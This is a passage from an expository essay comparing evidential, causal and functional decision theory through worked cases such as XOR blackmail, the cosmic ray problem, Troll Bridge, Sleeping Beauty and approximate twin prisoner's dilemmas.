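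The model with two decision functions does better. A smoke-loving Fiona in the mirror case sets the output of the smoke-lover's function, and that output controls her act only if she is a smoke-lover. If she isn't, the other function controls the act and returns "refrain". She therefore never has to consider being a surviving robot that smoked and fell ill. Smoking comes out ahead by 0.5 × 10 = 5, and she smokes. The smoke-lovers' choices are:

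| | Demski's original case | Mirror case |
|---|---|---|
| **Eve (EDT)** | Almost always refrains | Smokes |
| **Carl (CDT)** | Smokes | Refrains |
| **Fiona (FDT)** | Smokes | Smokes |

Smoking is better for a smoke-lover in both cases, and only Fiona chooses well in both. In the original case, she ignores a correlation that does not depend on her decision function. In the mirror case, she takes into account, as Carl does not, that her present calculation guides only robots who share her desires.

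It is debatable whether she is entitled to use that fact. Another commenter retold the mirror case with a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds, worth 10, and torments evil people with itching for life. Someone who can't tell whether she is good, and who lives among mostly evil people, seems right to leave the sword alone. If she felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, she could infer that she was good, but the story rules out such introspection. On this view, CDT gives the correct answer, and an agent who takes the sword is relying on information she isn't supposed to have.

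Fiona's partial answer is that the good person's function can't put the sword into an evil person's hand. She can say this without claiming to know that she is good. But the argument works only if she sets the output that belongs to her real desires without being able to tell which output that is. If she could tell, she would know her desires, and Eve, given the same information, could use the tickle defence.

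The commenter who devised the mirror case traced both failures to this peculiarity. An EDT smoke-lover considers it possible that it dislikes smoking, yet values that possibility using the utility function of a robot that likes smoking. To be consistent, it should value each possibility by the utility function it would have there. Both kinds of robot would then do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of which kind a robot is. In Demski's original case, smoking would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 more than refraining, and Eve and Carl would both smoke. They would no longer disagree, but robots that dislike smoking would smoke too.

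### How much ignorance Eve needs

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed. He defends them as a plausible extrapolation from AI systems of the time and a fair model of how poorly people know their own values, but would have preferred an example that didn't depend on a design flaw.

One commenter proposed a case in which EDT and CDT seemed to recommend different actions. An agent is considering a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 50%, but she can give up 10 to run a calculation that will revise it to either 1% or 99%. Running it and then attempting the mission only if the answer is 99% has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5, so Carl, who follows CDT, runs it. The commenter worried that Eve, who follows EDT, would skip the calculation and attempt the mission, because agents who attempt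 it have usually seen the 99% answer. The reply was that Eve conditions on everything she knows, including that she hasn't run the calculation. Agents who attempt the mission without running it do badly, so she runs it. The commenter withdrew the example and kept it only as an indication of how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

The formulas for FDT and EDT thus give different answers in the smoking lesion whenever the model makes smoking evidence of the lesion. But the two theories give an actual agent different advice in this case only if she can't learn what she wants. A stronger case against EDT would need a bypassing correlation that remains when the agent knows her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that XOR blackmail contains one, since an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even if her self-knowledge is perfect.

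## Which other cases separate functional from evidential decision theory?

In XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether the rumour is true. A greedy predictor who never lies finds out, and also forecasts how the homeowner would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor sends it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and she won't. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) If the predictor is infallible, there are four possibilities:

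| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **No termites** | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| **Termites** | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

Eve, the EDT agent, receives the letter. This rules out the top right and bottom left cells, so if she pays she has no termites, and if she refuses she has them. She compares −$1,000 with −$1,000,000 and pays.

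Eve would also pay if the predictor were less reliable. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice she makes, and 1% of houses with such rumours have termites. Once she receives the letter, her chance of having termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses. She therefore values paying at about −$1,100 and refusing at −$500,000.

The comparison looks different before any letter arrives. With an infallible predictor and the same 1% chance of termites, the two policies have these expected values:

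- Pay if the letter comes: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse if the letter comes: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000

Paying doesn't make termites any rarer. It only means that the predictor writes to Eve in 99 cases out of 100 instead of one. Over 100 such rumours, she would expect to hand over $99,000 and still have one infestation, as she would if she always refused. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who can predict Eve well can keep taking her money by sending her good news. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* would put the paying policy at −$11,000, because it charges the homeowner $1,000 even when she has termites and no letter comes. Refusing is still better.)

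### Self-knowledge and ratifiability

Under the tickle defence, Eve smokes because she already knows her own desires, but the defence doesn't help her here. Even if she knows exactly what she wants and that she is about to pay, the letter still makes refusing evidence of termites. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she refuses only if she assigns paying a probability of zero, which leaves her unable to evaluate it. They cite James Joyce's complaint that a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on somebody else first finding the best act and convincing the agent that she will choose it.

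They also say that ratifiability, the requirement that an act still look best to an agent who has decided on it, can't keep her from paying. This is right if the predictor foresees the physical act. But suppose the predictor foresees only Eve's decision, and Eve could fail to carry it out. If she holds the letter and has decided to pay, she has no termites and would save $1,000 by failing to pay, so paying is not ratifiable. If she has decided to refuse, she has termites, and paying by mistake would only cost her another $1,000, so refusing is ratifiable. An evidential theorist who accepts the requirement can therefore refuse, but must then defend it in cases where it rules out every option, as it did when Death made both Damascus and Aleppo unstable choices.

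### Carl and Fiona refuse for different reasons

Carl, the CDT agent, holds the state of his house fixed, so paying leaves him $1,000 poorer whatever probability he gives to termites. If he has the letter and expects to refuse, he is sure that he has termites, so he values refusing at −$1,000,000 and paying at −$1,001,000. But in his hypothetical for paying, he still has both the letter and termites, which means that an infallible predictor has made a mistake.

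Fiona, the FDT agent, also holds the state of her house fixed, but she lets the letter vary. If she has termites, she imagines that if her function had returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter. She would have lost the $1,000,000 without getting the chance to pay. If she has no termites, returning "pay" brings the letter and costs her $1,000. She therefore values paying at −$10,990 and refusing at −$10,000, so refusing is $990 better for her, compared with $1,000 better for Carl.

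### Updateless EDT refuses too

An updateless EDT agent, who conditions on her whole policy and not on the letter, calculates the same two values as Fiona and refuses to pay. Her policy is no evidence about termites, because agents whose policy is to pay have termites as often as agents whose policy is to refuse.

Eve pays because of a correlation that the letter creates. Termites and her disposition to pay are independent, but together they determine whether the letter comes. This makes the letter a collider, so once she knows it has come, each is evidence about the other. An agent who doesn't condition on the letter treats the two as independent. XOR blackmail is therefore an objection to EDT with updating, and an evidential theorist can answer it by giving up updating.

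An updateful agent may still pay even if her theory includes logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to differ from EDT here, and it does if the agent first uses the letter to estimate her chance of termites, then holds that estimate fixed while she imagines a different choice. But in Pearl's notation, an observation written beside a do-term applies to the world after the intervention. If their formula is read that way, she first imagines being a payer, then conditions on the letter and concludes that she has no termites. When she does the same for refusing, she concludes that she has them. Her figures are then the same as Eve's, so she pays.

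### The cosmic ray

In the next case the agent observes nothing, so updating can't explain the disagreement. She can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the problem to show that an evidential agent's choice can depend on what she already expects to choose.

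As in Newcomb's problem, Eve can't evaluate an act that she is certain she won't take. One could reply that nobody should be that certain, since a stray ray could always interfere, but in the cosmic ray problem that possibility itself causes her trouble. If she takes $100 only when a ray strikes, then taking it is evidence that one has struck.

Suppose the ray strikes one time in 1,000, and let q be Eve's probability, before she deliberates, that she will intend to take $100. Given that she takes $100, the chance that a ray made her do it is

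(1 − q) × 0.001 / [(1 − q) × 0.001 + q × 0.999]

She subtracts $1,000 times this chance from the $100, and makes the corresponding calculation for the $1:

| Eve's probability of intending to take $100 | Chance of a ray, given that she takes $100 | Value of taking $100 | Value of taking $1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 | $1 | $1 |
| 0.5% | 16.6% | −$66 | $1 | $1 |
| 2% | 4.7% | $53 | $1 | $100 |
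| 50% | 0.1% | $99 | $0 | $100 |

The switch comes at about 0.9%. Below that, the risk of a hospital bill outweighs the extra $99.

An Eve who expects to take $1 takes $1, and an Eve who expects to take $100 takes $100. Both face the same payoffs and the same rays, and both predict themselves accurately, but the first almost always leaves with $99 less. More self-knowledge makes her position worse, because the surer she is that she will take $1, the more strongly taking $100 indicates a ray.

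Carl and Fiona can both value the acts without knowing q. Carl treats the chance of a ray as 0.1% whatever he does, so he values taking $100 at $99 and taking $1 at $0. Fiona chooses her function's output and allows for the chance that a ray reverses it. She values the output "take $100" at 0.999 × $100 + 0.001 × ($1 − $1,000) = $98.90, and "take $1" at 0.999 × $1 + 0.001 × ($100 − $1,000) = $0.10.

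An agent who *conditions* on her function's output, instead of intervening on it, gets the same $98.90 and $0.10, because the ray strikes equally often whatever the function returns. Fiona's advantage here therefore doesn't come from intervening. The conditioning agent's choice no longer depends on q, provided q isn't exactly 0 or 1. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that works this way, though they say nobody has formally defined conditional probabilities for false statements about what a function returns.

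An evidential theorist can make the same repair by treating her options as decisions instead of bodily movements. Carl needed a similar repair when he ignored the risk of falling off a mountain ridge. The evidential theorist could also reply, correctly, that a sensible person has no reason to start out more than 99% sure of taking $1, but this relies on her having good expectations about herself before she consults the theory. Treating options as decisions is the better reply because it works for almost any expectations.

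### Paying for a red light

In 1981, David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, accused evidential theorists of recommending that agents manage the news, like an ostrich that hides its head from danger. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the accusation but think Newcomb's problem is a poor example, since FDT also recommends taking one box, and for reasons other than managing the news. They offer a case in which EDT disagrees with both CDT and FDT.

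Captors secretly toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will eventually release their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. First they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 90% and otherwise green, and if it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. The captors erase his memory after each choice. He is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees red.

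If John doesn't pay, red is evidence of tails, and his chance of torture is 90%. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself, and he may have seen green in the first round, which would be a good sign. Red is then weaker evidence of tails, so his chance of torture is lower conditional on his paying, although the coin has already landed.

The exact figures depend on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that seeing red tells him only that the light is red at least once. His chance of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, and EDT tells him to keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the reverse. No two lights that John sees are then alike. On seeing a dim red light, he calculates:

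- Doesn't pay: 0.45 / 0.5 = 90% chance of torture
- Pays: 0.4725 / 0.545 = 86.7% chance of torture

Paying costs him at most $2 over the two rounds. Under EDT, he pays if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

Isaacs and Levinstein say that CDT and FDT agents both refuse, since neither the act nor the output of John's decision function affects the coin. An updateless EDT agent evaluates each policy before the light comes on. John's chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and paying costs him $1.09 on average, so this agent also refuses.

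This case improves on XOR blackmail in that it needs no uncanny predictor. John only has to know that he would make the same choice twice. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Eve would buy a blindfold to stop herself from making a later choice that she regrets in advance. John, by contrast, has no later choice that depends on what he learns about the coin, and he pays only to make bad news less informative.

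Isaacs and Levinstein say that the tickle defence plainly fails, because John's choice matters and his feelings beforehand don't. That seems right about his desires. But if he already knew what he does in the other round, he would learn nothing new from paying now, and he would save the dollar. They concede that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject this requirement because it sometimes forbids every act.

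### Ahmed's reply and counterattack

Arif Ahmed, the evidential theorist who added a random coin to the Death case, disputes what "ostrich-like" means. As Isaacs and Levinstein report, he argued in 2021 that every standard theory is ostrich-like in some senses of the word, and that in others not even EDT is. He would reserve the word for a theory that tells people to change their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is wonderful. Eve wouldn't take such a pill, because by her current beliefs it makes nothing better. So EDT doesn't recommend self-deception, but that doesn't explain why John should pay, and Isaacs and Levinstein say their objection doesn't depend on the word "ostrich-like".

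Ahmed also argues that causal theorists have a worse problem. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy has a proposition written on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice of two bets on it:

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Both bets are on the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause Suzie to take Bet 2. She can't affect the past, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether the proposition is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the proposition is false and she is certain to lose $1. An EDT agent takes Bet 2 and is certain to win $1.

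This is a serious problem for Carl, but it gives no reason to prefer Eve's theory to Fiona's. Fiona's choice has to be worked out from her formula. Whether a given past leads her to take Bet 2 depends on what her function returns, so when she imagines it returning "Bet 2", she imagines that the proposition is true, and she takes Bet 2 as well. Her choice would be less clear if the slip listed exact physical states of the past without mentioning what they cause, because she would then have to decide whether those states vary with her output. An evidential theorist who rejects CDT because of this bet still has to explain why she would pay the termite blackmailer.

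### Doing nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, criticises EDT without using predictors, lesions or memory loss. Someone owns a computer that freezes now and then. She has no technical skill and there is no repair shop nearby, so she can try to fix it herself or leave it alone. It seems obvious that she should leave it alone, for two reasons:

1. Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
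2. Tinkering with it will make it less likely to work.

Vassend argues that an evidential theorist can't accept both reasons. Suppose Eve's computer has a 2/3 chance of getting through the week if she leaves it alone, and a 1/3 chance if she tinkers. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will tinker, her overall probability that it gets through the week is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. Learning that she will leave it alone raises this to 67%, so the first reason is false by her standards. The same is true if she gives tinkering any other nonzero chance, because her overall probability is then below 2/3.

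Vassend overlooks an exception to the proof. He multiplies an inequality by the probability of each act, which preserves the inequality only if that probability isn't zero. If Eve is certain that she will leave the computer alone, her overall probability is 2/3 and she can accept both reasons. As with the cosmic ray, what she can say about her options depends on what she expects to do.

Eve still makes the right choice, since 2/3 is more than 1/3. Vassend replies that people often lack such figures and instead reach the verdict by reasoning from the two claims, so an adequate theory should allow that reasoning. In his preferred version of CDT, the causal graph describes only the computer. Doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged, and tinkering changes them, so both claims can be true.

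An evidential theorist can replace the first claim with the claim that leaving the computer alone is mildly good news. Vassend objects that Eve then can't base her overall probability that the computer won't freeze on its track record. If it has frozen in about one week out of three, he says, she should be able to give it a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. But the track record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered, so Eve can use it to set the probability that the computer won't freeze if she leaves it alone. Her overall probability should be lower if she might tinker. This seems to answer the objection.

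He also argues that if evidential theorists may arrive at their conditional probabilities in any way they like, including by causal reasoning, they can match every verdict of CDT, which leaves the two sides nothing to dispute. He can fairly ask where Eve gets her probabilities, but here she can get them from experience with computers that people tried to fix and computers that they didn't.

Vassend doesn't discuss FDT, so we have to work out its verdict. Fiona's function affects the computer only through her act, so she values leaving the computer alone at 2/3 and tinkering with it at 1/3, and she leaves it alone. She can't accept both claims any more easily than Eve can, because in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT her graph contains a variable for her own output, and her overall probability is again an average over its possible values. The same is true of Carl if his graph contains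 a variable for his act. Vassend's result therefore depends on leaving the choice out of the graph, and it doesn't separate FDT from EDT.

### Which disagreements survive without updating

Eve pays the blackmailer and rigs the light because an observation has made her act evidence about something it doesn't affect. Updateless EDT avoids both mistakes. It is no help when the correlation is there before the agent observes anything, as with the predictor who reads a gene or Demski's robots, who don't know their own desires. Those earlier cases still separate FDT from updateless EDT, while the ones in this table do so only if the agent confuses her decision with what her body does:

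| Case | Eve (EDT) | Fiona (FDT) | Step that separates them | Does updateless EDT still differ from FDT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XOR blackmail** | Pays | Refuses | Conditioning on the letter | No |
| **Cosmic ray** | Takes $1 if nearly sure that she will | Takes $100 | Conditioning on the bodily act instead of the function's output | Only if a "policy" means what the body does |
| **Red light** | Pays | Refuses | Conditioning on the light | No |
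| **Faulty computer** | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | None | No |

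## Does functional decision theory collapse into evidential decision theory?

If Eve, the EDT agent, stopped conditioning on her observations and on what her body does, she would make the same choices as Fiona, the FDT agent, in both XOR blackmail and the cosmic ray problem. So some decision theorists suspect that FDT is just EDT with these two fixes, and that an agent who has made them gains nothing by also intervening.

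### Three changes

Getting from EDT to FDT takes three changes. The agent evaluates the output of her decision function instead of her act, she stops conditioning on what she has observed, and she intervenes instead of conditioning. She could make them in any order, but the dispute is easiest to see if intervening comes last. Let A be the act, O the observations and V the winnings. F is the function's output, or her whole rule if it matters what she would do after other observations. The quantities are then:

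- EDT: E[V | A = a, O = o]
- With the output in place of the act: E[V | F = a, O = o]
- Without the observations: E[V | F = a]
- FDT: E[V | do(F = a)]

An agent who maximises E[V | F = a] follows *evidential FDT*. People who think FDT collapses into evidential decision theory think that, for any sensible agent, this quantity equals the one FDT maximises. By Pearl's rules, the two are equal if nothing upstream of the output also affects the winnings by another route. A gene that influences the output would break this condition if a predictor also read the gene to decide the winnings. So the question is whether an agent who understands her own reasoning could ever be in such a situation.

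FDT and evidential FDT could also be "the same" in several senses. Their followers might always choose the same acts, which is enough for anyone who only wants advice. They might also assign the same expected utility to every option. Even then, Fiona would need a graph of logical dependence, while a follower of evidential FDT would need only probabilities. They would also disagree about what to do if the evidence ever failed to match the logical dependence.

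### Arguments for the collapse

Suppose an agent wants there to be many planets in the universe, and an unknown law of physics affects both how many there are and whether creatures like her evolve a taste for chewing gum. The law can influence her choice only through her tastes and impulses. Once she has taken these into account, her decision about whether to chew gum gives her no further news, good or bad, about the number of planets. This is the tickle defence again, applied to laws of nature instead of lesions.

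Impulses the agent can't foresee seem to be an exception. Suppose that 10% of the time she ignores her conclusion and acts on impulse. Two laws are equally probable. Under the first, the impulse is always to chew, and under the second, it is always to refrain. If she starts out equally likely to reach either conclusion, the probability of the first law is 55% given that she chews, but 50% given only that she *concludes* she should chew. The correlation disappears once she regards herself as choosing her conclusion and not her final movement, which is the change from act to output.

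Ordinary conditioning may also cover logical facts. Suppose an agent learns to make predictions from a large record of past decisions and their results. The record doesn't mark which of her uncertainties are mathematical and which are empirical. When she conditions on taking one box, she revises her beliefs about what her function returns, and therefore about what anyone else who runs it will do. A designer could stop observations from changing her mathematical beliefs, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to. On this view, "logical EDT", in which the agent's probabilities cover mathematical facts, is simply EDT with a reasonable model of the world. The argument makes it plausible that Eve needs no special mechanism to cooperate with a twin, but it doesn't settle whether she should also ignore some of the correlations she learns.

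The people who developed FDT and updateless decision theory disagreed about whether to use interventions. Wei Dai formulated updateless decision theory in terms of conditioning from the start. His agent evaluates an option by conditioning on a statement of the form "source code X outputs policy Y", using probabilities that leave it uncertain about such statements. Dai has said that he finds this simpler and more elegant than FDT's graphs and knows of no compelling argument for them, though he accepts that the evidential version has unsolved problems. He declined to be a co-author of the FDT paper, partly because readers would have wondered whether he had changed his mind.

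MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. They think so because the two theories seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Their claim is about the theories' verdicts, and they still list the two as separate theories. Demski's robots are a partial counterexample because their situation is well defined, although the robots can't find out what they want.

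### A bookmaker's argument

Abram Demski makes the more ambitious argument that intervening is a mistake wherever it gives different values from conditioning. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that one can "Dutch-book" any agent whose expectations in her hypotheticals differ from her conditional expectations, by offering her bets that each attract her but together lose her money.

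The predictor who reads a gene provides an example. Suppose that the opaque box is full with probability 95% given that Fiona takes one box, and 5% given that she takes both. If she starts out equally likely to do either, then on intervening she puts the probability at 50% for both options. A bookmaker offers her two deals, which are off unless she takes both boxes:

1. Before she decides, he offers her $10 in return for a promise to pay him $100 if the opaque box is full. Conditional on her taking both boxes, she expects the promise to cost her $5, so she accepts.
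2. As she makes her choice, he offers to cancel the promise for $40. In her hypothetical for taking both boxes, the promise costs her $50, so she accepts again.

If she takes both boxes, she loses $30 whether or not the opaque box is full.

This argument does less damage to FDT than it first appears to, because it works best against an agent who is undecided and considers each offer separately. As Fiona becomes surer that she will take both boxes, her 50% falls. When she is 99% sure, it is 5.9%, so she would pay at most $5.90 to cancel a promise that she originally expected to cost $5. The gap can remain large for an act she will almost certainly reject, but then the bookmaker rarely collects. Demski notes in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that the loss is proportional to the probability of the act, and says he isn't sure how persuasive the argument should be. An updateless agent who knew that both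 offers were coming could also refuse them because together they would cost her $30.

### Conditioning on the impossible

Evidential FDT requires a value for E[V | F = a] even if a isn't what the function returns. But what a function returns is a mathematical fact, so an agent who had worked out all the consequences of her beliefs would give every output except one a probability of zero, and she couldn't condition on those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares give this as their reason for supplying FDT with a graph. Though Christiano had argued for EDT in his previous post, in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) he considers the need to condition on such events an important argument for CDT.

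A defender of conditioning can answer that real agents aren't mathematically omniscient. While Eve is deliberating, she doesn't know what her function returns, so she can give each output a nonzero probability. This works until she foresees her own decision, which in an easy problem may happen before she has evaluated the alternatives.

She could add a little randomness to her function, so that every output is possible. But the results of random choices may be a poor guide to what would happen if she chose the same output deliberately. Suppose she normally takes one box, and the predictor forecasts her normal choice with 99% accuracy but can't foresee the random exceptions. When she randomly takes both boxes, the opaque box is still full 99% of the time, so taking both appears to be worth $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one. If she acts on those figures, she starts taking both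 boxes, and the predictor starts leaving the opaque one empty.

Fiona can evaluate an output of probability zero because do(F = a) sets the output by intervention. But she needs a graph that already specifies what would follow from that output, so the problem of impossible conditions favours FDT only if we take that graph as given.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* is a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to her, or stay where she is, which is worth 0. If she crosses and the mathematical axioms she reasons from are inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. The axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic, which hardly anyone doubts, so crossing looks safe. The agent crosses only if she can prove that it is a good idea. She considers crossing as follows:

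1. Suppose that she crosses. Then she has proved that crossing is safe.
2. Crossing is safe only if her axioms are consistent, so in effect she has used them to prove their own consistency.
3. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent.
4. So the axioms are inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

She stays where she is. (This is an informal version of the proof, which relies on a related result called Löb's theorem.)

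As with the lesion, an internal fault would lead the agent to a certain choice and also harm her by another route. If her axioms are inconsistent, they prove everything, including that she should cross, and they also set off the troll. But the lesion determined which decision function controlled the smoker's act, whereas this fault affects what the function itself returns. Conditioning on the function's output instead of the act therefore doesn't remove the correlation. Nor does self-knowledge, because the agent discovers the correlation by reasoning about herself.

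An agent who intervenes cuts the arrow from the axioms to her output. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the axioms are inconsistent, she values crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so she crosses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski treats the case as a real problem for EDT, even though he also argues there that conditional expectations are the right ones.

It is less clear that staying put is foolish. An agent who crosses only when she has a proof has some reason to worry about what finding that proof would reveal. The argument as given also covers only agents who act on proofs, while most agents act on probabilities. But one can't simply stipulate that crossing is worth 10. In a good hypothetical, the value of crossing would depend on how likely the agent independently thinks it is that her axioms are consistent, and one would need a way to obtain a graph that gives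 this result. *Troll Bridge* is still the best reason to doubt that conditioning and intervening always agree.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the appendix to *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar asks why anyone should use logical causation instead of a highly updateless EDT. He wants a theory that gives the right answer for the right reason, but he says he is unsure whether his own intuitions are evidential or causal. Most of his cases, such as the twin dilemma, count only against physical CDT. The case that bears most directly on the choice between logical causation and updateless EDT is the proof that an agent will either die soon or burn $10, but not both.

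He considers several responses. She could burn the money because doing so is good news. She could refuse because burning it wouldn't keep her alive, or because she would have wanted to commit to refusing before she found the proof. One could also deny that the situation can arise. Hebbar thinks that followers of both EDT and FDT have to stop updating on observations, so a trustworthy stranger's message couldn't put her in this position. It is also hard to see how she could deduce the claim by mathematics alone if burning money had no logical influence on her survival.

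They have to stop updating to avoid *double counting*, which the Sleeping Beauty problem illustrates. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads.

Suppose that Beauty is a thirder, so that on waking she gives tails a probability of 2/3. Suppose also that she follows EDT. If she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts at any other waking too, so she expects to win $2 altogether if the coin landed tails. She compares two sums:

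- On waking: 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = about $0.33
- Before going to sleep: 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50

She accepts a bet that she would have paid to avoid the night before. In fact, she accepts odds of up to 4:1, risking almost $4 to win $1, although in advance she would have risked no more than $2. She has counted the extra waking once in her probability for tails and again in the number of bets she expects to win. The largest loss that each kind of agent will risk to win $1 is:

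| | Counts only the present bet (CDT) | Counts the bets at both wakings (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| **Thirder (tails 2/3)** | $2 | $4 |
| **Halfer (tails 1/2)** | $1 | $2 |

The right figure, judged in advance, is $2, which a thirder reaches by following CDT and a halfer by following EDT. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski generalised this result, claiming that both pairings amount to updateless decision theory. He withdrew the claim after Dai pointed out that the three theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's choices, as the absent-minded driver problem illustrates.

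Halfing doesn't protect Eve in general. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that in a variant of the problem, halfers can be Dutch-booked as well as thirders. In one version, two Beauties share a bank account. One can wake only in a white room and the other only in a black room. Each room has a 1/4 probability of being the only one in use, and both are in use with probability 1/2. A Beauty who wakes in the white room can rule out the case where only the black room is in use, so she thinks both are in use with probability 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree on this because she knows exactly who and where she is.

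If each Beauty takes her own choice as evidence of the other's, both will accept a bet that wins $1 if both rooms are in use and loses $3 if only one is, for the same reason as before. Suppose a bookmaker has already sold them a joint bet, which looked slightly favourable in advance, that loses $2.50 if both rooms are in use and wins $2.60 if only one is. Overall, they lose $0.50 if both rooms are in use and $0.40 if only one is.

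*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes that such results are decisive and traces them to a "pragmatist" outlook. Someone who believes something with probability 2/3 can reasonably bet on it at 4:1 if winning pays twice and losing costs once. That explains how the thirder's odds can differ from her beliefs, but she still accepts bets that she would have paid to avoid.

Fiona could face the same problem. Her function's output determines what she does at both wakings, so if she gave tails a probability of 2/3, she would also accept odds of up to 4:1. She avoids this only because, under FDT, she disregards the fact that she is awake, and an updateless EDT agent avoids it in the same way. Double counting is therefore a good reason to stop updating on observations, but it gives no reason to prefer intervening to conditioning.

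Disregarding observations may not be enough, because mathematical discoveries can cause double counting too. Suppose two people with a shared bank account each try to prove a different conjecture, and each conjecture has an independent 50% chance of being true. Each person finds a proof if and only if her conjecture is true. Anyone who finds one may bet that both conjectures are true. If the pair choose a betting policy in advance, each bet should risk no more than $1 to win $1. But someone who has found a proof, and takes her choice as evidence of the other person's, will risk up to $2 to win $1. Hebbar would let agents update to some extent on mathematical arguments but not on observations. They must then treat a calculation they do in their heads differently from one they read off a calculator, a distinction he calls "arbitrary and ugly".

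### Twins who are not quite identical

In *Troll Bridge*, the agent who intervenes seems to do better than the one who conditions. Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* describes a case where the opposite may be true. No real agent computes an ideal decision theory exactly. She samples a few possibilities instead of considering them all, and uses rules of thumb for the hard parts. Another agent who aims at the same ideal will take different shortcuts, so the two run different algorithms:

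```
                    +---->  her version of it  ---------->  her act
                    |
the ideal theory ---+
                    |
                    +---->  the other's version of it --->  the other's act
```

Fiona intervenes on the output of her own version of the theory. This doesn't change the ideal theory or the other agent's version, so she calculates that the other agent's choice stays the same. Defecting then dominates, as it does for Carl, the CDT agent. An agent who instead conditions on her own output learns something about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other agent will probably do.

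To put numbers on this, suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, independently of the other, and initially thinks it is as likely to recommend cooperating as defecting. If one of them cooperates, the probability that the other does too is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If she defects, it is 18%. With the payoffs of the original dilemma, the options have these values:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
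|---|---|---|
| **Conditioning on her own output** | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| **Intervening on her own output** | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The agent who conditions cooperates as long as each agent follows the ideal theory more than about 51.6% of the time. Two agents who condition usually get $1,000,000 each, while two who intervene get $1,000 each.

Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an FDT agent cooperates with somebody who runs "a close approximation of" her algorithm. Kollin objects that they don't explain why an approximation would be enough. One possible explanation is that the two agents could be running exactly the same algorithm. Kollin thinks this is far too unlikely, since there are so many ways to approximate a theory. But how likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. Here, Fiona gains $1,000,000 if the other agent cooperates and only $1,000 by defecting,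 so a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exact match would be enough. If defecting were worth $300,000, she would need a 30% chance.

The agents might also follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin answers that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in the same place, because he treats an agent's theory as one large table of situations and acts. Two tables that differ in a single entry are different logical facts. This seems too strict, since Yudkowsky and Soares give each input its own variable, so a disagreement about one problem needn't matter in another. Kollin argues more persuasively that real dilemmas are rarely simple enough for anybody to follow the ideal exactly.

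Agents might agree on standard ways to approximate the theory. This would help agents that condition by strengthening the correlation between them. Agents that intervene would need a standard precise enough to make their algorithms match exactly, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

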